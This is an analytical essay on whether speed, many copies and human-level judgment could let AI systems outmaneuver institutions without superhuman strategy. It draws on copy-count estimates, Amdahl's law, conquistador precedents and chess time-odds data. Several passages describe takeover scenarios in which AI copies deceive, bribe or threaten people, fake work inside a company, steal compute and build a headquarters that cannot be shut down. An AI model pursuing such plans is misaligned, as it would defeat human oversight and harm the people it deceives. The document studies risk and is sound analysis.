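# Can speed, many copies and human-level judgment replace superhuman strategy in AI systems?

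## The argument and what it assumes

According to the substitution argument, human-level judgment combined with greater speed and many copies can replace superhuman strategy. An AI system that plans about as well as a competent general or chief executive could outmaneuver an army, a company or a government, because it would plan many times faster and in many places at once. Many other accounts of the danger from advanced AI start from a system far more intelligent than any person, which wins by finding plans nobody else could find.

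Holden Karnofsky made a version of this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog, Cold Takes. After recapping the usual story, in which a superintelligent system hacks, manipulates and invents its way to power, he argued that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people (he put the first population at several hundred million copies) and command more resources. He compared them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks that would be reason enough to worry, even if none of them were geniuses.

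The argument has four premises:

1. Models can reach the strategic judgment of a competent human strategist by learning from human text. Strategic judgment is skill at choosing actions toward a distant goal when others respond, information is incomplete and results come late.
2. Running faster gives an advantage in a contest.
3. Running many copies gives a further advantage.
4. Institutions cannot adapt in time.

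If premise 1 fails, speed and copies only produce more bad plans sooner. If it holds but premises 2 and 3 fail, the system is just one more competent strategist among many. Premise 4 is that the system's opponents adapt too late, even though companies, armies and governments can change their procedures, hire help and run AI systems of their own.

### Learning strategy from text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next word of a text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the weights slightly at each step until its predictions come close to what people wrote. This is imitation learning, in which developers train a model to reproduce what people wrote or did, without rewarding it for the outcome. Premise 1 relies on the hope that good prediction requires some grasp of the thinking behind the words.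 A model that can convincingly continue a general's memoir or a negotiator's email has probably learned something about how generals and negotiators reason.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that argues for building AI without goals of its own, gives several reasons why a model trained to imitate people could surpass them. The model learns from almost all written sources, so it can plan with broader knowledge than any single person has. It can use search programs and write new tools for itself. Its running instances can also exchange information much faster than people can talk or type. The paper even suggests that self-replication alone may be enough to take such a model past human capabilities. This is very nearly the substitution argument, but the paper offers it as a possibility and has no measurements to support it.

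The same paper gives a good reason for doubt. Predicting text teaches a model what people would say, which can differ from what is true. The paper's example is a sports pundit who understates his confidence to protect his reputation. Strategists also have reputations to protect, and a published account of a victory may leave out the luck, the secrets and the plans that failed.

After training a model to imitate, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. This works best when results are quick and easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests, so it suits strategy poorly. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post that presents strategically competent AI as something that might help bring about a pause in AI development, notes that high-level strategy gets sparse or no feedback from reality and depends on human evaluation. A merger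 or a war takes years, and nobody can rerun it a million times with small changes. Training in strategy therefore has to rely more on the written record than training in programming does. The post is still fairly optimistic about training AI in strategy, because the target is clearer than in philosophy and high-level strategy is continuous with lower-level kinds that are easier to teach.

Another argument rests on AI's track record. *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), from the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, points out that AI could not do arithmetic reliably in 2021, and that by August 2026 it was settling century-old conjectures every week. Anyone who expects AI to keep improving at mathematics and code while staying bad at strategic planning is therefore making a strong prediction against recent history. This seems right, but computers can check answers in mathematics and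 code, so progress there is weaker evidence about a field where they can't.

### What a copy is

A copy is one running instance of a model. The developer can make another by loading the same weights onto more chips, without new training. Copies share their weights but may receive different information and instructions, so one can read a rival's financial filings while another drafts letters to the rival's suppliers. Neither has access to what the other has found unless a person or a program passes it along.

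An AI system differs most from a human staff in how easily it can be copied. An army that wants a second first-rate planner has to find one or spend twenty years training one, but anyone who has the weights of a first-rate AI planner needs only the computing power to run it again. But the copies also share their mistakes, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand independent advisers.

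### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways in which a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence, as the EA Forum's entry on the term paraphrases him, consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains this last form by comparing humans with other animals, since one kind of mind can do some tasks that another, in practice, cannot.

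The substitution argument is that the first two forms can replace the third: even if a good human strategist could have thought of every plan the system has, the system's speed and number of copies make up the difference.

Bostrom's view gives the substitution argument limited support. He held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in their "direct reach", the tasks each can do for itself, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. A fast population of human-level researchers might therefore design a smarter successor that could then win, but that win would still rely on superhuman strategy. The substitution argument makes the stronger claim that the population could win without the successor.

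His bar for collective superintelligence is also high. The systems it has to outperform include governments and corporations, which already consist of many intellects. A data center running ten thousand copies therefore does not qualify through numbers alone.

Speed and numbers are also not interchangeable. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Numbers help when the work can be divided, but the workers then have to communicate, which takes time. A group might also benefit from its variety of knowledge and approaches, but the guide discounts this advantage because a single fast system could also try varied approaches at different times.

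People have long disagreed about how much extra minds add, and readers of the guide debated it too. One claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, so that total output hardly depended on the number of scientists. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one strongly doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. The page did not include the data behind the first claim, and the dispute was not resolved. On either explanation, though, a thousandfold increase in minds produces much less than a thousandfold increase in results, and premise 3 has to be consistent with that.

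### A rival threshold

The substitution argument requires only a competent human's judgment. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post, instead urges people who worry about AI to watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, defined as AI agents "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The post says the relevant skills are those of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen, and it lists three: modeling and predicting people and groups; social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting as things change.

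The definition takes an AI's situation and resources into account. A brilliant planner confined to a laptop with no money is not strategically superhuman, because it cannot take action that rivals the most capable human groups. One commenter raised roughly this case as an objection, and the author replied that the definition already covered it. Another commenter objected that the threshold could keep moving. If people use AI to strengthen their own organizations, the best human groups get better, and AI might never cross the threshold however powerful it became. The author agreed that the threshold moves, but expected many ways of augmenting people to be open to AI systems as well, with the exception of brain-computer interfaces.

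The two thresholds are closer than they look, because the 2025 definition measures what an agent can accomplish in its actual situation, so speed and copies count toward it. A system with ordinary judgment, a large budget and a hundred thousand copies might qualify, but only if the substitution argument is correct. The thresholds differ in what counts as a warning sign. Under the substitution argument, a test that places a model's judgment level with a good human planner's is already alarming. The 2025 post predicts that existential risk will come no sooner than strategically human-level agents, and probably soon after them, but it sets its threshold at the point where an agent can beat the best organizations.

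*Can the AI afford to wait* tentatively sets the bar lower than either. It suggests that the least capable AI able to attempt a takeover might still be below human level at many cognitive tasks and superhuman at many others, with much the same odd weaknesses as present models. Such a system would be easier to catch out.

### The limit on speed

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as millions of instances that absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He also assumes that each instance in this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, whereas the substitution argument assumes only human-level judgment. His speed figure is still useful, as is his caveat that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold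 the system back.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out the arithmetic of this problem in 1967, for computers with several processors. Take a piece of work that lasts one unit of time. Some share of it, s, will not go any faster whatever the worker does, because it consists of things like waiting for someone's reply. This is the serial fraction. The remaining share, 1 − s, goes k times faster and so takes (1 − s)/k. The new total is s + (1 − s)/k, and the speedup, the number of times faster the whole job gets done, is

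speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a campaign to win over a company's shareholders takes a human team 100 days, 20 of which are spent waiting for other people. An AI system that does the other 80 days of work ten times faster would finish the campaign in 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If it worked a hundred times faster, the campaign would take 20.8 days, a speedup of about 4.8 times. Even if the work took no time at all, the 20 days of waiting would remain, so the campaign could not go more than five times faster.

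| Share of time spent waiting (s) | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same formula applies to extra copies, with k as the number of copies, but only if the rest of the work divides perfectly among them, which it rarely does.

The size of s depends heavily on the plan. Breaking into computer networks mostly involves machines that respond in a fraction of a second, while getting a law passed involves waiting for committees. The same model could therefore be fifty times faster than people at one kind of contest and barely twice as fast at another. A strategist who knows this will choose plans that involve little waiting.

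The formula also limits less than it seems to. It bounds how soon one job ends, but not how much thinking goes into each move while the other side decides, or how many jobs run side by side. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores both points using a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes for every day outside. The room turns out to be surprisingly useless for people. They can't send an email or test a prototype from inside, they age a year per visit, and their work still has to wait for real-world steps after they come out. The clearest exception is a race in which the first to finish takes nearly everything. For example, a year's head start could be worth millions of dollars to a hedge fund.

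A mind on a computer escapes most of these troubles. It does not age, and it stays connected. A web page that loads in one second would feel like a six-minute wait, but the mind can work on another task in the meantime. According to the essay, people who doubt the value of speed tend to picture the sealed room. That is a fair criticism of some skeptics, but it leaves open how much a strategist gains from more time to think, which probably varies from one contest to the next.

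### Whether institutions can keep up

Organizations tend to be slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a Target employee who can react at once when somebody steals chewing gum, but only because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. If nobody had planned for a particular kind of theft, the company would have to work out a new response through meetings, which would take much longer.

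*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and a co-author, applies the worry to whole societies. AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and societies would then have to make consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. At ten times the pace, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted a little over a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations, later said that with only a day to decide, the group would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

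The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a contrary view. One of his slides on AI as a normal technology is headed "Adoption happens at human speed", and the figures on it date from a time when about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. If organizations adopt AI slowly, AI systems also gain access to budgets, factories and weapons slowly, and institutions have longer to prepare. But slow adoption also delays defenders, while an attacker with no compliance checks to pass can adopt a new model the day it appears.

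The argument is weakest here, because speed and copies are advantages only over an opponent who lacks them. If a government can run the same model at the same speed and in greater numbers, premises 2 and 3 favor the government. Karnofsky considered this "balance of power" objection and answered that it fails if AI systems, including the ones people rely on for help, share goals that differ from ours and coordinate with one another. But that answer relies on an assumption about AI systems' goals that is not among the four premises. Without it, premise 4 depends on who gets the systems first and who puts them to use faster.

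### Capability and motive

The substitution argument concerns whether AI systems could outmaneuver institutions, not whether they would want to. Karnofsky explicitly set motive aside and asked what would happen if AI systems tried. Amodei likewise thinks his country of geniuses would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, but he considers that "if" the key question, and his answer to it is long and uncertain. Evidence for the argument's premises could not show that AI systems are hostile, but it would matter even if no AI system ever formed a hostile goal, because a government or a criminal group could supply one.

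### Where each premise meets evidence

The most direct tests of Premise 1 come from settings that require judgment about other people or distant results. Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances, shows how far a system can get by learning from human games. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tests foresight through a contest to predict how new ventures would fare. Crisis war games test whether a strategist that learned largely from books behaves sensibly when the stakes are high.

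Chess provides evidence on the first three premises because researchers can vary thinking time, the number of players and the use of imitation separately and measure what each contributes. Outside games, the closest case for premise 2 is persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers in a conversation. Premise 3 depends on how many copies the available computing power could run, how often models make the same forecasting errors, and what large teams of agents accomplish together, from a mathematical proof to less clearly defined work. The espionage campaign that AI agents largely carried out tests speed and numbers against real targets. It is also the main test of premise 4, since the targeted institutions had to notice it and respond.

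## An estimate of how many copies could run

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained one has enough machines to run many copies of it at once. In a 2022 post, Holden Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level AI would arrive around 2036, as a single model able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He then asked how many copies its developer could run on the computing power used to train it.

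### The arithmetic

Karnofsky took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power such a model would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. The unit is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. His footnotes put training at about 10³⁰ operations and running one copy at about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives the total running time:

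10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. In the post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs are estimates. The training figure is about ten times what Cotra's report projected would be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of one of the report's estimates of what would be needed. The running figure is a tenth of the report's central estimate, though well within its error bars. Either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would change the answer as follows.

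| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 32 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹⁴ | 3.2 billion |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹³ | 3.2 billion |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 10³¹ | 10¹³ | 32 billion |

Even the lowest of these populations would outnumber the US armed forces, and the highest is about four times the number of people alive. The estimate is therefore very imprecise, but it is hard to arrive at a small number.

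The more computing power it takes to train the first human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run on the first day, because a bigger training run needs bigger machines. Karnofsky noted that the report's central estimates would have given him a higher figure. If training took less computing power, the developer could run fewer copies at first, but more developers could train a human-level AI.

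The figure of 300 million counts copies running for a year each, not copies running at once. If the training run lasted only a hundred days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Some readers asked whether the developer could pay to run them, since training might use up its whole budget. Karnofsky answered that a developer that could raise the money for a speculative project could probably raise at least as much again once the project had worked.

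### Speed and copies share one budget

Amodei considers both the number of copies and their speed, which Karnofsky's calculation leaves out. Both assume that a developer can use its training hardware to run the model. Amodei expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to be large enough to run millions of instances. To illustrate the danger, he asks the reader to imagine being the national security advisor of a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes.

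Fifty million minds at ten times human speed do as much thinking as 500 million at human speed, so his imaginary country is about as large as Karnofsky's population. But speed and copies draw on the same computing power. If one of Karnofsky's copies thinks at roughly human speed, running it ten times faster takes ten times as many operations per second, and the 320 million copies become 32 million. A developer can run more copies, faster copies, or something in between. Speed and copies are separate advantages, as in the substitution argument, but a calculation that takes the maximum of each counts the same chips twice.

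### Counts from existing machines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 2,000 times less than Karnofsky's figure of 10³⁰. By his estimate of the computation each copy needs, it would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year. But the computation used in training runs has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach 10³⁰ in a little under five years.

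A more direct method is to count the text that the machines produce. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that the company's models generated around 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The next step was to decide how many tokens make up a day of human work, and the group tried two ways:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By this measure OpenAI could deploy about 80 million workers.
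- On software tasks that take a person an hour, the model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. By this measure the company could deploy between 2.4 and 24 million.

Combining them gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This counts only tasks that AI could already do. The group also tried a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, which it estimated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. That gave only about 100,000 workers, so two reasonable methods differed by a factor of about seventy for the same company in the same month.

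Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) extended the count from one company to the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 percent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025. The group modeled how fast these chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. The speed depended mostly on the length of the input. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000, which is more typical of long agent work, they could produce only 500 million. Assuming each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, the chips could support about 570 million simultaneous streams of text with the shorter input and about 14 million with the longer one.

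Thirty-five tokens a second is about four times Epoch AI's earlier estimate of human thinking speed, but models use many more tokens than people do for the same task. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed between 48 minutes and almost eight hours for a software task that takes a person one hour. So an agent on this cheap, slow setting is not clearly faster than a person. Developers can serve a model much faster, but then each chip serves fewer copies.

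Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models, or billions running on cheaper ones. They based this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, and warned that slow data center construction could delay the result. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion, assuming cheap models. Karnofsky's 2022 figure of several hundred million falls within Li and Bye's forecast, years before the date he gave. However, the forecast counts agents running on current models and does not assess whether those models have a competent strategist's judgment.

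Capacity is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. If capacity kept growing at that pace, overestimating today's population tenfold would make the forecast only about eighteen months too early. The pace may not hold, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

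### What a present-day count would need

Counting the copies that one organization could run today requires knowing how many chips it controls, what share of them it could divert from training and paying customers, how many agents each chip can sustain, and how much work each agent does. The number of chips is roughly known for the largest companies. For the whole world, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of 15 million H100 equivalents (chips counted in units of Nvidia's H100) in January 2026. That total would run some 36 million copies if each needed as much compute as Karnofsky assumed and the chips were as busy as Epoch AI assumed OpenAI's were. But it can't substitute for one organization's count because, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, the top developers don't control much of that compute.

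The number of agents per chip is harder to estimate, because the leading companies do not publish the size or design of their models, so Epoch AI had to use Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in. Outsiders also don't know how much text a typical agent keeps in view, and changing that assumption alone moved the estimate fortyfold. Artificial Analysis now runs a benchmark that should help, by replaying real coding sessions and recording how many agents a system can sustain per megawatt of power. But any such figure will soon be out of date, because the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

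The largest unknown is how much computing a day of strategic work takes. Epoch AI could convert tokens into an equivalent number of human workers because software tasks have a known human completion time and a test for whether the program runs. Nobody has a similar figure for planning a merger or a military campaign. If good strategy takes a hundred times as much computing per human hour as debugging does, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many strategists as programmers.

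### From headcount to power

Karnofsky thought the initial population could grow. The copies could earn money and rent more hardware, which might quickly bring their number into the billions. They could also research ways to run more copies on each chip. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader, so together they could form a virtual economy at least as big as the human one.

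One critic of the post doubted that anyone could put so many workers to use. A manager at a commodity trading firm who suddenly received a thousand new staff, or a million, would have to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop them from getting in one another's way. Knowledge workers are much harder to direct in bulk than drones watching a city. New inventions also have to go through prototypes, trials and regulators before they earn anything, and the developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up. The critic acknowledged that more capable copies could manage the others and that scientific research may divide up better than most work. Even so, managing them is one more reason to expect diminishing returns from extra copies.

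The critic also thought that governments would be involved from the start. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing has become cheaper since, but a project near that scale would still attract governments, which might prefer weapons and surveillance to research. Rivals might sabotage the project before it finished.

Yet the same critic found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and did not think it depended on the large numbers. Karnofsky's appendix supports this reading with a second scenario, in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems and leave most of the world's computers free. One AI could then break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few people, earn money and rent more machines, while looking like an ordinary trading business.

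This makes the conclusion less sensitive to errors in the arithmetic, but it weakens the case that copies can substitute for superior strategy. In the second scenario, the AI has almost no copies when it most needs them. Its success depends on whether it can hide, steal computing power and choose its human partners well, which depends in turn on its skill and on how badly people secure their computers. It gains a large population only after it has succeeded at these tasks.

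### Shutdown and rival AI systems

A population on rented servers is also vulnerable because people can switch the servers off. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thought a large population could probably find a way around it. It would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where it could safely run servers and build equipment. The AI systems could bribe, deceive or threaten people into buying the property in their own names. Copies inside a company might fake evidence that they were working for it while using its data center for their own plans. Systems that already operated military drones could defend territory or make a deal with a government. The critic added that governments competing over AI could build hardened sites with their own power supply and willingly hand them over to the AI systems.

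Karnofsky called the appendix speculative and offered these as examples, so refuting one would not refute his argument. In all of them, until a headquarters exists, the copies depend on machines that their opponents control, and a single clumsy approach to the wrong person could expose every copy. More copies can make more approaches, which also creates more chances to get caught. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but he pointed out that in civil wars and revolutions people start fighting very quickly once they see an opening. The same applies to the defenders, since nearly everyone would have a reason to unite against an AI takeover, although humanity's record of uniting against global problems is mixed.

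Karnofsky's answer to the "balance of power" objection assumes that AI systems would cooperate, so the relevant comparison is between their total number and resources and those of humans. He said little about why they would cooperate, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. When a reader suggested that even small differences in goals might break up such an alliance, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that systems developed in very similar ways would probably be more like one another than like people. This argument is more convincing for copies of one model than for models from competing companies, so the relevant number may be how many copies one developer could run on its share of the world's chips.

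### Small forces that toppled states

Historical conquests offer another way to test whether an attacker needs superior numbers or superhuman plans. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three cases from the early 1500s in which a few hundred to a thousand Europeans overcame much larger powers within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, then marched back to the coast and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He recruited the survivors, but the Aztecs drove him out of the capital with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro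 entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting Pizarro had said would be peaceful, and ruled through puppets. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men. By 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that were far richer than Portugal and sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He credits the rest to the strategic and diplomatic cunning the conquerors had gained from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could study what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for generations. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*,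 a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the attacker never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

Matthew Barnett and others objected that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. European epidemics killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, and smallpox wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command before the final siege. Kokotajlo answered that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even a 90 percent loss of strength would have left the Aztecs and Incas vastly stronger on paper. The second answer is weaker, because a society that loses most of its people may lose nearly all its ability to organize, so its strength may fall by more than its population does. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after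 reading three histories of the conquests.

Equipment is a second difficulty. Steel armor resisted many Aztec weapons, and small groups of horsemen broke infantry that had never faced cavalry. In the talk, Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that Cortés's men were nearly destroyed several times. The gap was narrower in the Indian Ocean, but Portuguese ships, armor and cannons were still somewhat better. None of the three cases shows ordinary strategists winning without any advantage in equipment.

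The local allies matter most. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up about 1 percent or less of Cortés's army. One participant in the discussion of the talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and looked for outside allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied much of the army, were fighting a war of their own. On this account, a small foreign force tipped an existing conflict and then kept control by leaving local rulers in place. An AI system could attempt the same, but it would need a society with a comparable division to exploit. Kokotajlo imagines a human faction with AI advisers defeating a faction without them, after which the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

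The choice of cases matters too. Kokotajlo argued in the essay that the conquistadors had few failures, but in the talk he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved. He says he is not a historian, and three successes are not enough to estimate the odds for the next attempt.

The precedent shows that an attacker can bring down a state without superhuman intelligence and with a tiny fraction of its resources. It also weakens the hope that AI systems would defeat themselves by quarreling, since the conquistadors won despite fighting and betraying one another throughout. But it provides almost no evidence about the effect of having many copies, because the conquerors were outnumbered, and little about speed. Their advantage was experience that their opponents lacked. A human-level AI would know about these conquests from books, but so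 would the governments it faced. Opponents with more warning have also done better. Japan, for example, faced far stronger Western powers in the 1850s, but it rebuilt its army and economy on Western lines and kept its independence.

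## Chess: what thinking time, extra players and imitation each buy

The conquests in the Americas and the Indian Ocean involved skill, allies, equipment and disease all at once, so people still argue over which of them mattered. Chess allows cleaner comparisons because testers can vary one thing at a time. Every game has a clear result, and chess programs now play so much better than people that they can grade individual moves. Testers can therefore measure how much each substitute for better judgment helps.

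### Rating points

That price is in Elo points. The Elo rating is a measure of playing strength in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Rapid rating*, a glossary entry, gives the example of a player rated 1500 facing one rated 1700. Dividing the 200-point gap by 400 gives an exponent of 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16, so the weaker player can expect 1/(1 + 3.16), or 0.24 points a game. Over a hundred games, that could mean 24 wins and 76 losses, or 48 draws and 52 losses.

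*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) gives chess ratings below 1000 for beginners and above 2500 for grandmasters. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. With a gap of 400 points, roughly that between a strong master and a world champion, the weaker player's expected score is 1/11, or 9 percent. Speed or many copies can replace superhuman strategy only if they can make up gaps of about this size.

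### Thinking time for engines

Chess engines search through possible moves and score the resulting positions, so extra time lets them look further ahead. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* from 2021, each of eleven engines played against itself, with one side getting twice as long per move. Stockfish 14, one of the two strongest, scored 55.4 percent with two seconds a move against one second, a 38-point rating advantage. The table shows how many points six of the engines gained from each doubling. The last column is an estimate, calculated from those gains, of how much extra time would close a 400-point gap if every further doubling brought the engine's average gain.

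| Engine (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Time needed for 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 (3700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 20,000 times |
| Dragon 2.5 (3650) | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 1,300 times |
| Stockfish 11 (3500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 42 times |
| Clover 2.4 (3200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 22 times |
| ProDeo 3.1 (2800) | 127 | 92 | 112 | 88 | 14 times |
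| Fruit 2.1 (2700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 11 times |

To close the gap, Fruit would need about three and a half doublings of thinking time and Stockfish 14 more than fourteen. These figures are too low for the strong engines, because their gains shrink as thinking time grows. Each doubling gained Dragon 2.5 roughly four fifths as many points as the one before. If that continued, its total gain would level off at around 250 points, and no amount of time would close the gap.

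The measurements are rough. Stockfish 14 gained less from its third doubling than from its fourth, which is probably noise, and the tester called the ratings "imaginary" because each engine had played only itself. But the pattern holds for most of the eleven engines. Blass (2026) recalled in a chess programming forum thread, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, that a doubling used to add about 70 points, and said that today's top engines gain almost nothing. Blass gave no measurements, but the 2021 matches also suggest this.

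Some of the shrinkage is specific to chess, where two very good players usually draw. Stockfish 14 drew 84 percent of its games at the shortest time limit and 89 percent at the longest, while Fruit never drew more than 44 percent. When nearly every game is a draw, even a clearly better player can't score much above half. A war or a takeover battle has no known ceiling of this kind, so extra thought might keep helping for longer there.

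*Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, allows a more direct comparison between time and quality. Stockfish 17 is about 165 points stronger than Stockfish 14 when both have the same time and start from positions that produce few draws. In games with ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match Stockfish 17. The developers also claim in the Stockfish 17 release notes that it analyzes games at least six times faster at about the same quality. But when both sides started with six times as much time, Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind with eight times as long as Stockfish 17, and needed about sixteen times as long to match it.

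The weaker engine needed a larger speed advantage when its opponent had longer to think. If strategy works the same way, making up for weaker judgment would take less extra speed in a crisis that lasts hours than against an opponent who has months to plan. Two versions of one program are weak evidence for this, though the shrinking gains of the other engines suggest the same pattern.

The page also compares extra thinking time with extra threads. An engine can split its search among several threads, which examine the same position in parallel. In older tests with short games, Stockfish was 327 points stronger on eight threads than on one, but a single thread given eight times as long beat the eight threads by 66 points. In longer games, eight threads gained 179 points and eight times the time gained 218. The project estimates that the eight threads were a little over 80 percent as efficient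 as an eightfold speedup. In later tests with 64 threads, the efficiency was about half in very fast games and higher in longer ones.

This supports the view that ten times the speed beats ten times the workers, but the loss from dividing the work is surprisingly small. However, threads are close to an ideal team because they work on one problem, share a memory of the positions they have examined, and don't need to exchange explanations. Copies of a language model that exchange written messages will probably lose more.

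### Thinking time for people

Studies of human players mostly measure mistakes instead of rating points. Vidulich and Tsang compared the games of 20 grandmasters who played both a normal tournament and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee, in the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999. The players had about three minutes per move in the normal tournament and 7.5 seconds, about one twenty-fourth as long, in blitz. A chess program measured how much worse each move was than the best one available, in pawns. The average loss per move nearly doubled in blitz, from 0.20 to 0.38, and 18 of the 20 players did worse.

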